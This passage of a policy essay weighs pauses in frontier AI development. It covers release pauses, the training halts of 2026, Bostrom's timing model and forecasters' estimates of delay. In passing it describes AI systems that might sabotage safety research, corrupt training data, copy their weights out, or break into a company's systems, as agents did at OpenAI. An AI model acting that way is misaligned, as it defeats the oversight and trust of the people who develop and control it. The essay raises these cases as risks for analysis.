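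The last row is the most awkward for supporters of a release pause. A company that can't offer its new model to customers can do research with the chips that would have served them. It may not much mind the pause, because it may already have a reason to hold the model back. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would also help their competitors.

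### Dangers inside the company

The lower half of the table matters more the longer companies use their models internally before release, and that period has varied a lot. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. A release pause would make this period indefinite.

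Models also tend to have more freedom inside a company than outside it. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Kwon and Casper note that an internal research system may be able to read the company's code, change some of it and start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. Delaney and colleagues say that a model or a malicious employee might sabotage safety research or corrupt the next model's training data, and that the damage could build up over several generations of models before anyone noticed. They also say that an employee might use an unrestricted model to plan a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon, and that either a model or an employee might copy the weights outside the company.

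Kwon and Casper's most important point is that internal use is "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it", because the work companies do with their internal models determines which products exist later and how soon. Regulating only products therefore means intervening only at the end of the process.

Defenders of a release pause can reply that release multiplies the number of people who can misuse a model. A company has a few thousand employees, whom it can vet and monitor, while a popular product has hundreds of millions of users. For deliberate misuse, I expect this difference to outweigh the extra freedom that models have inside companies.

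The number of users matters much less when a model misbehaves by itself, because one company can run tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did in July.

The defender can also add rules for internal use. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a small example, and the Marcus and Rempel Garner plan could include stricter ones. This is probably the best way to rescue the proposal, but such rules are hard to write. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, both require large developers to review their safeguards before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. Kwon and Casper explain that a definition is difficult because a model can pass gradually from experiments to everyday work without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. Stricter rules on internal use also make a release pause more like a development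 pause, because companies increasingly use their current models for the research that produces the next ones.

### What outsiders would see

When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Regulators learn from all of this, even if the company tells them nothing. They don't have these sources of information about a model that the company keeps internal.

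The gap between what companies have and what the public can see is fairly small at present. Pistillo cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Suppose that time horizons go on doubling every 3.6 months. A lead of two months then means that the internal model can handle tasks about one and a half times as long:

$$2^{2/3.6} \approx 1.5$$

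After a one-year release pause, with research continuing at full speed, the lead would be 14 months:

$$2^{14/3.6} \approx 15$$

This is only a rough illustration, because the doubling rate may change and the time horizon doesn't measure danger directly. But it shows how quickly public knowledge would go out of date. Voters and legislators would be arguing about AI based on models far weaker than those available only to staff at a handful of companies.

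The natural answer is to make companies report. Both state laws already require large developers to send regulators regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. However, Kwon and Casper found that regulators receive summaries without the underlying data, and have no independent way to check them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reaches a similar verdict: 

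in that 2026 paper, the researchers describe policymakers and the public as ill-equipped to measure or govern the risks, and propose specific facts that companies should publish or give to regulators.

Under today's laws, a release pause could reduce what regulators learn. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must give the Commission a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper write that if a model never reaches the market, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a similar weakness. Its main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company. A company could therefore run a very capable system internally for years with little chance of detection unless an employee spoke up.

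These problems do not rule out a release pause in principle. Legislators could require the reports when a model is trained or used internally, and evaluators with continuing access, as in Amodei's first step, could check them. But legislators would have to make those changes before the pause began, or they would stop getting information about the models just as the gap started to grow.

### Learning from gradual release

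Another argument against holding products back is that people adapt to AI by using it. Ng made this case in 2023, saying that new technology is rarely perfect the first time and that the practical course is to release it in a limited way, watch for harm, fix what goes wrong and then release it more widely. If companies hold everything back for two years and then release the result, schools, banks and software firms face one very large change instead of the series of small ones they would face if companies released a slightly better model every few months.

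The weeks before the Marcus and Rempel Garner essay gave some evidence for this. A science fiction publisher had to stop taking submissions because it received more machine-written stories than it could handle, colleges were rushing to deal with plagiarism, and several Wall Street banks had banned their staff from using ChatGPT. These were real problems, but people found out what the chatbots could do and began to respond. Reading a safety report probably would not have prepared them for those particular problems.

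The argument works against a total release pause, but much less well against the pause on *large-scale* deployment that Marcus and Rempel Garner proposed. Drug trials are also a form of gradual release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several intermediate options that companies can match to the level of risk, including gradual release, access for approved users only, and hosted access. For example, if a model is good at hacking, a company could give it first to the people who maintain important software, so that they can fix security flaws before others get access.

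Gradual release also depends on someone acting on the results, and Microsoft's chatbot Sydney is a discouraging example. According to Marcus and Rempel Garner, disturbing incidents occurred months before the formal launch, and Microsoft probably knew about them. The small-scale trial had revealed the problems, but the company launched the chatbot anyway. In drug approval, a regulator can refuse to let a company go on to the next stage. Without a regulator that has the same power over AI companies, a staged release mostly serves to warn the public.

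Some harms also give people no chance to learn in stages. A company can withdraw a hosted model after it causes problems, but it can't recall open weights. And a model may behave well with a thousand users and still help the one user in ten million who wants to build a weapon. Gradual release deals well with frequent, visible and reversible harms, which are also the harms a release pause handles best. For those harms, gradual release would probably achieve much of what a pause would, with fewer drawbacks.

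### The effect of lost sales on research

A release pause might slow research, though the argument so far has assumed that research would continue at full speed. Frontier research is expensive, and companies pay for it partly from sales and partly with money from investors who expect sales later. A company that could not sell its new models would still earn money from its old ones, but customers would have less reason to pay more each year, and investors would want to know when the pause would end.

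Companies would also lose information from users. In 2023 LeCun attributed part of OpenAI's lead to its many users, whose data helped the company improve its models. Under a release pause, developers would have to rely on their own staff and testers to find a new model's faults.

A release pause would also free the chips that companies would have used to serve new models and the time that staff now spend on launches, which would tend to speed up research. Whether this outweighs the effect of lost revenue probably depends on how long the pause lasts. During a three-month pause, a company with cash reserves could get more research done by using the spare chips, but during a three-year pause it might struggle to pay for its next data centre. A short release pause could therefore speed up research, while a long one would in effect become a development pause. The long pause is the greater concern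 for people who want research to continue unharmed, and the short one for people who fear recursive self-improvement.

A pause on products would also hurt a company that depends on selling access to its models more than one with a large advertising business, which can make money from a model without releasing it. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's plan to have the Grok model read more than 100 million social media posts a day and choose what each user sees. This would affect all of those users, but a simple ban on releasing new models might not cover it, because nobody would be selling Grok to them.

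EU rules partly address companies' internal use of unreleased models. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights. A release pause would need a similar rule. Without one, it would favour companies that can use their models to improve other businesses they own, and models that were never officially released would still affect the public.

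## What would be lost by waiting?

If better AI would save lives, some people will die because of a pause. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei's company sells AI, which is a reason to be cautious about his forecast, but the argument holds even if AI achieves much less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could eventually prevent one in ten of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about six million more deaths.

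A year's pause need not delay the benefits by a full year, though. In medicine, the slow part may be clinical trials rather than finding drugs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss this objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and agree that trials are a bottleneck. How much a pause would delay treatments depends on why trials are a bottleneck. If the only problem is that trials take years, a drug found a year later reaches patients a year later. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, a pause in discovery mostly shortens the queue.

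Benefits that AI has already delivered are better evidence than forecasts. One example is self-driving cars, which Kapoor and colleagues describe as safer than human drivers. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But most of the proposed pauses would not take such benefits away. Companies could keep selling existing products, and Hendrycks would exempt narrow models, which might well include the software that drives a car. We would lose whatever benefits the next general-purpose models could have added.

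The medical advances lost by waiting probably matter more than the lost economic growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has modelled how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's benefits. If AI halves death rates as well as raising incomes, the acceptable risk rises from 4% to 25% or more, he explains in *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. People value extra income less as they get richer, but extra years of healthy life keep much more of their value. The case against waiting is therefore much stronger if AI will greatly extend life than if it will mainly make people richer.

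### When does waiting pay?

Let $p_0$ be the chance of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, $p_1$ the chance if they wait, and $c$ the share of AI's benefits that the delay would cost. Count a catastrophe as worth 0 and a good outcome without delay as worth 1. Going ahead is then worth $1-p_0$ on average, and waiting is worth $(1-p_1)(1-c)$. Waiting pays when

$$(1-p_1)(1-c) > 1-p_0$$

or, rearranged,

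$$c < \frac{p_0-p_1}{1-p_1}$$

Suppose a delay would cut the risk from 20% to 17%. The delay is then worthwhile if it loses less than 0.03/0.83, or about 3.6%, of the benefits. If those benefits would otherwise flow evenly for fifty years and then stop, 3.6% is about 22 months' worth.

The starting risk has only a small effect on how large a loss a pause can justify. A fall from 5% to 2% is also three points, and it justifies losing 3.1% of the benefits, which is nearly as much. But someone who thinks the risk is only 5% would have to believe that a pause could remove most of it.

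In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimated what customers would lose if an AI lab put all its computing power into safety research, then followed its original development path late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that starts a year late can repeat the original research with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. If safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and get nothing for the first two.

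Gan does not combine the two losses into one measure, but putting them into the formula gives 0.80 for waiting and 0.25 for going ahead. That result depends almost entirely on the 75% starting risk, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the starting risk were 10%, waiting would not be worth losing 13% of the benefits, even if it removed the danger completely.

The formula leaves out several things:

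- **A pause could raise the risk.** If a less careful rival took the lead, for example, $p_1$ would be higher than $p_0$ and no delay would be worth it.
- **Some outcomes are worse than zero.** A permanent AI-backed dictatorship might be worse than extinction. Other disasters would leave most people alive, and so should count for more than zero.
- **The losers are different people.** Someone who dies during the delay gets nothing from the safer world that follows.
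- **Other dangers continue.** In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), the examples are synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, whose risks a superintelligent AI might reduce.

The last of these is easy to add. Let $b$ be the chance that some other disaster, which advanced AI would have prevented, destroys everything during the delay. Waiting then pays when

$$(1-p_1)(1-c)(1-b) > 1-p_0$$

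In the example, if the delay costs 2% of the benefits, it is still worthwhile as long as $b$ is below about 1.6%.

Counting future generations changes the answer much more. Suppose a good outcome would last a million years, with the benefits spread evenly. A ten-year delay then loses one part in 100,000 of the benefits, and a fall in risk of less than a thousandth of a percentage point would justify it. The three-point fall would justify waiting 36,000 years. On this view $c$ is close to zero, and the decision depends on how AI risk compares with all the other risks. McAleese likewise concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with the sum of the others, and to increase it if not.

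### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom made the argument for long delays himself in 2003, but in his 2026 paper he deliberately leaves out future generations and asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence. He compares their situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, but the disease could kill the patient first.

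He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch that kills everyone with probability $x$ still raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33%.

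In practice people can also launch later. Bostrom gives everyone a constant yearly death rate of $m_0 = 1/40$ before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$ as safety research advances. The best time to wait is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

and if the fraction is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. For instance, if the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, $r$ is about 0.105 and the best wait is eight months. The table gives some other results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

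| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. They are short when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done.

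The formula also gives a rule for when to stop waiting, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$. If the risk falls by a tenth a year, that threshold is about 19%. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach the threshold, but not the threshold itself.

Bostrom then tries a series of more realistic assumptions and argues that they don't overturn the basic pattern. The best launch date can still change a lot. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, people in the simple model should launch at once. If they value future years 3% less for each year they have to wait, they should hold off for 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should again launch at once.

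Bostrom's best-known result comes from dividing the wait into two phases. Safety researchers can only study weaker systems until superintelligence is technically possible, when they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore assumes a burst of progress at that point, with risk falling, for example, at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and then 25% a year for another year, before progress slows again. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

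In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away by default and the starting risk is 20%. If people could choose the speed of development, they should skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch. The pause lasts exactly as long as the period of fast safety progress in the model, so its length follows almost directly from the assumed schedule.

The assumption is reasonable, and Amodei's view that researchers learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023 supports it. But nobody has measured how quickly safety research would progress at that stage.

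Bostrom does not treat any of this as a policy recommendation, partly because a real pause could go wrong in many ways. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. A pause could cause a recession, or discredit the people who asked for it if it came too early and seemed pointless. It could also become permanent. He finds a voluntary pause by the leading company alone relatively attractive, since it requires no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up.

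### Replies to Bostrom

In Bostrom's model, the launch is the only dangerous moment. The final wait is mostly a release pause, but the Hugging Face incident happened before release. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful AI system around, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger one. If training is dangerous, rushing to the point where the final pause begins adds risk. The final pause is also riskier than in the model, because the lab must control a system it doesn't yet trust while studying it. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, but expects the main trade-offs to carry over to more gradual deployment.

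The model's death rate is also too high for the near future. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population each year, but his model uses 2.5% because he turned 40 years of remaining life into a constant yearly risk, when most of those deaths are decades away. This makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be.

Using the real death rate of 0.8% a year lengthens the best wait from eight months to nearly eleven years, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%. (The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.) In the earlier example, the risk would take about 18 months to fall from 20% to 17% at this rate of progress. In Bostrom's model 3.8% of people die in that time, just over the 3.6% limit, but at the real death rate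 only 1.2% do. So even someone who cares only about people alive today could have good reason to wait for years.

Many critics object to leaving out future generations. One reader commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view himself but thinks it may be part of a sensible one. He added that governments in practice act more as if they serve existing citizens than everyone who might ever live. That may be true of pensions and public debt, but voters could still care whether humanity goes extinct.

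The narrow viewpoint may still be useful for predicting what AI companies will do. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Better safety methods might therefore not always reduce the total risk, because they could persuade such people to launch sooner.

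In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model measures well-being and ignores most of what people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

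Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that patients decide about their own surgery but still benefit from someone working out the odds. An AI launch, however, would affect everyone at once, so people couldn't each decide for themselves. Bostrom explains that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. If a majority voted for delay, some of those with more to gain would lose their only chance to benefit, while an early launch would risk the lives of younger people who would rather wait.

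Medical progress may ease this conflict. Bostrom notes that if effective anti-ageing treatments arrived without superintelligence, much less would be lost by waiting, and a delay of as long as 50 years might make sense. A pause that exempted narrow medical models would leave that possibility open, so people who want a long pause have a good reason to support faster medical research.

### Spending the effort on institutions instead

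Kapoor and colleagues think the argument about speed gives too much weight to the models. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of that transformation. They criticise AI executives who assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They also criticise opponents of the industry who share that assumption and so see slowing the growth of capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. In November 2026 they announced a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, to work on what they think both groups neglect.

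In medicine, for example, they would ask whether researchers could do more drug testing in computer simulations and how to reform the agencies that approve new drugs. Such changes could bring treatments to patients sooner even during a pause, because researchers would get more out of the models they already have.

They favour a wide range of safety defences and call resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so society has to be able to cope with misuse. Preparing hospitals to keep working through a cyberattack is useful whether the attacker has a new frontier model or an old open-weight one.

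They are also less convinced than many AI researchers that progress is about to accelerate out of control. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They still take the possibility seriously enough to plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

Resilience is a good answer to harms that people can recover from, which probably include most cyberattacks and job losses, but not to a permanent loss of control. It also takes time to build. Hospitals and regulators change over years, while the time horizons METR measures for AI models double every few months. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", and object mainly when preserving the status quo becomes an end in itself. Someone who agrees with them about reforming institutions could therefore still support pacing, as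 long as campaigning for it does not use up the political attention those reforms need.

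## How much have pauses slowed AI, in practice and in models?

No frontier company has stopped all of its development, so the real cases are short halts to part of the work or to a single product. These cases show how quickly work resumes, but not how much the halts will delay a dangerous capability, because nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone without them. Forecasters use models of AI progress to estimate such delays, and their estimates range from a few days to about a year, depending on what stops.

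### Halts to training

The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause did not stop any AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* covers a debate on pausing that Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted later that year. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and many had signed the letter, but nobody would argue for a simple six-month pause. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so a company could have complied with the letter without any delay.

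OpenAI paused some frontier training in the summer of 2026, though less than some headlines suggested. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused "certain frontier training" for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, including some for its next model, Astra, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

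OpenAI held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage after pretraining, for longer. It restarted the big run on 28 August. Even if that run stopped as early as 20 July, the day after agents broke into OpenAI's own systems, the hold lasted less than six weeks. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold after the restart.

Meanwhile, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the repairs came at great cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is not much for a company of that size. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI reviewed each job before letting it restart, and prioritized moving safety and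 alignment work onto the secured systems. So for a few weeks the halt shifted the company's research towards safety, as supporters of a development pause would want.

Astra was also slowed by a separate decision, which OpenAI announced on 7 August.

OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, which required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, and that this may be the first time a frontier company has promised to slow work on one of its own models because of the risk it posed to computer security.

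Anthropic did not follow at first. That same month it said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* said of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Three months later, Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it had to.

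Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and if that lasts, it could easily slow the company more than the pause does.

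### Halts to products

Italy's four-week suspension of ChatGPT is the best-studied release pause. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected mainly on privacy grounds, citing a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored their access on 28 April, after explaining its use of data more fully, giving people a way to object and adding an age check.

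In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected programmers. They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. To rule out anything that affected all of Europe, they compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change elsewhere over the same days. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so they probably recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT rather than by learning to work without it.

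A fall of half is hard to believe for a chatbot that was four months old. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same economists used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence that people got round the ban is more useful than these estimates for judging a release pause, because a pause in one country leaves the product running everywhere else.

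In 2026 companies mostly held models back before releasing them to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. These holds are harder to get around, but they can also be short. OpenAI slowed Astra in August and was selling it to the public as GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, at most four months after the announcement. Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models was still in force then.

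A regulator can also halt one use of a product without halting the rest. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that a week later Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. California could restrict freeway driving alone because freeways are clearly defined, but it's much harder to define which uses of a general-purpose model are dangerous.

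### How the AI Futures Project models a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's model tracks *effective compute*, which combines the computing power a company has put into training with the efficiency of its software:

$$E = C \times S$$

Here *C* is the total training compute so far and *S* is software efficiency. *S* doubles if researchers find a way to get the same result with half the computing power. They find such methods by running experiments, so *S* grows faster when a company has more chips for experiments, more researchers or better AI to help them. A higher *E* means better AI, which makes *S* grow faster. When this feedback loop becomes strong enough, progress keeps accelerating, which the forecasters call a takeoff or an intelligence explosion.

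The forecasters then place milestones at particular levels of *E*, including a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which can fully automate AI research, and a *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

Estimating how much effective compute a milestone needs is the hard part. The group used to base this estimate on METR's time horizons. The preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts instead from how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If they work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how quickly that gain doubles and extend the trend until the gain reaches the level that corresponds to AI doing all the coding.

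To study a pause, they change one input and see how much later the milestones arrive. The table gives their median results. Lifland reported the first three, and the last is from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| What stops | Main assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model, for six weeks | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities |
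| Use of each new model in capabilities research, for 14 days | The rule holds throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| The same, for 60 to 90 days | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |
| Capabilities research beyond 15% of a company's computing power | The cap starts in January 2027 | Roughly a year, to the intelligence explosion |

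These delays depend on a very fast baseline forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every forecaster expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. A policy that halves the speed of research adds six months if the milestone is six months away, but five years if it is five years away. Under a slower forecast, some of these measures would therefore cause longer delays than the table shows.

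### Why one late training run matters so little

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, so a ban on larger training runs would not have applied to them.

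A company that starts a training run late can use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks late needs only

$$6^{-6/52} \approx 0.81$$

times as much computing power for the same result. If the run would have taken ten weeks, it now takes about eight, so the company has already made up nearly a third of the delay when training ends.

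That alone doesn't reduce six weeks to three days. But the company can also keep improving its existing model with more reinforcement learning, and use the idle chips for experiments. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers would still have it after one large training run was halted.

The estimate is probably somewhat too low, as Lifland acknowledges. In the equation above, a new method instantly improves the value of all past training, including runs that finished years ago, but a company actually has to train a model with the new method before it benefits. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* explains that this makes the standard equation understate the effect of a sudden cut in training. The error should be small over six weeks but large over years, so a two-year halt to pretraining would probably delay dangerous AI by more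 than the six weeks you would get by multiplying the result.

Amodei called Anthropic's delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the model, because a six-week delay can erase much of one company's lead over a competitor while barely changing when someone first builds a dangerous system.

### Waiting periods

Research continues during a waiting period too, using the best AI that has already finished its wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They say the delays are short because the older AI is only slightly behind the new one.

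The delays are still more than twice as long as the waits, because a waiting period has more effect as progress speeds up. At today's pace, a 60-day-old model is a little worse than the newest one. If a company were making a year's worth of ordinary progress every month, that model would be two years of ordinary progress behind, and research that relied on it would be much slower. This is why Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which does little while the reaction is slow and more as it gets faster.

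Gould and Bostock point out that this falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing. Häggström is harsher about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, although the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he revised the comparison to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

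Even the modest figures assume a strict rule. In Lifland's calculation for the 60 to 90 days, the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to models that a company considers new, the company could keep updating an old model and use each update immediately. Anthropic's promise covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", so its effect depends heavily on who decides whether a model has done so.

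A longer wait would do more. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only nine months after they finish training it. Companies would then probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, which would reverse the usual order and give outsiders time to find a model's faults. An AI capable of sabotaging research would also get the chance to do so later.

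### Research compute caps

A cap on the computing power used for capabilities research takes effect at once, because it removes chips from research whether or not AI is doing much of the work. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an invented company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under their proposal, capabilities research would fall to 15%, and the freed chips would go to serving customers and safety research. They define capabilities research as anything that makes models more capable, including experiments, training, generating data and running AI agents to help with these, but admit that the boundary is hard to define.

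How much would such a cut slow progress? *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* works this out for a tenfold cut. Progress slows for two reasons. With fewer experiments, research effort falls by some factor *k*, which is less than ten because researchers can still think and choose their experiments well. Training runs also shrink, so the company needs better software to reach the same capability, and improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If *β* measures how quickly they get harder, progress slows by a factor of

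$$N = \left(k \times 10^{\beta}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

When *β* is zero, the slowdown is *k*, and as *β* grows, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. For instance, if research effort fell by a factor of four and *β* were 1, progress would be about 6.3 times slower. The median estimate is a slowdown of about six times, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8.

The cut from 64% to 15% is smaller, a little over fourfold. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation in which software progress is proportional to

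$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If labour stayed the same, the cut would slow software progress to about 52% of its previous speed. In practice, progress would slow further, because AI researchers need chips too.

A percentage cap weakens as companies buy more chips. If a company's computing power grows by 180% a year, then after about 17 months 15% of it will be more than 64% was at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold research at the same level. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

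The August proposal is stricter. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. Because auditors would struggle to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would pay for the work and give the results to its competitors. At the extreme, requiring all computing power to serve customers would amount to pausing development while keeping products on sale.

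elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap would slow research immediately, and the waiting period would matter more once AI did most of the research.

Some of the benefit might be available without slowing capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that can take extra chips for safety research from either customers or capabilities research. When the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking chips from customers early on cuts it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested, which also cuts capabilities research, lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. This result applies when the lab can give up only a limited amount of customer service. It suggests that a lab unwilling to slow down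 could still do much more for safety, though the risk of catastrophe would still be about one in two.

### What builds up during a pause

A pause can create an *overhang*, a build-up of progress that arrives all at once when the pause ends. In the 2023 debate, the worry was about chips. If companies stop training large models but chipmakers keep improving their products, the first models trained after the pause will use all the new hardware. Researchers would then face one big jump in capability, without the intermediate models on which they could have found and fixed problems.

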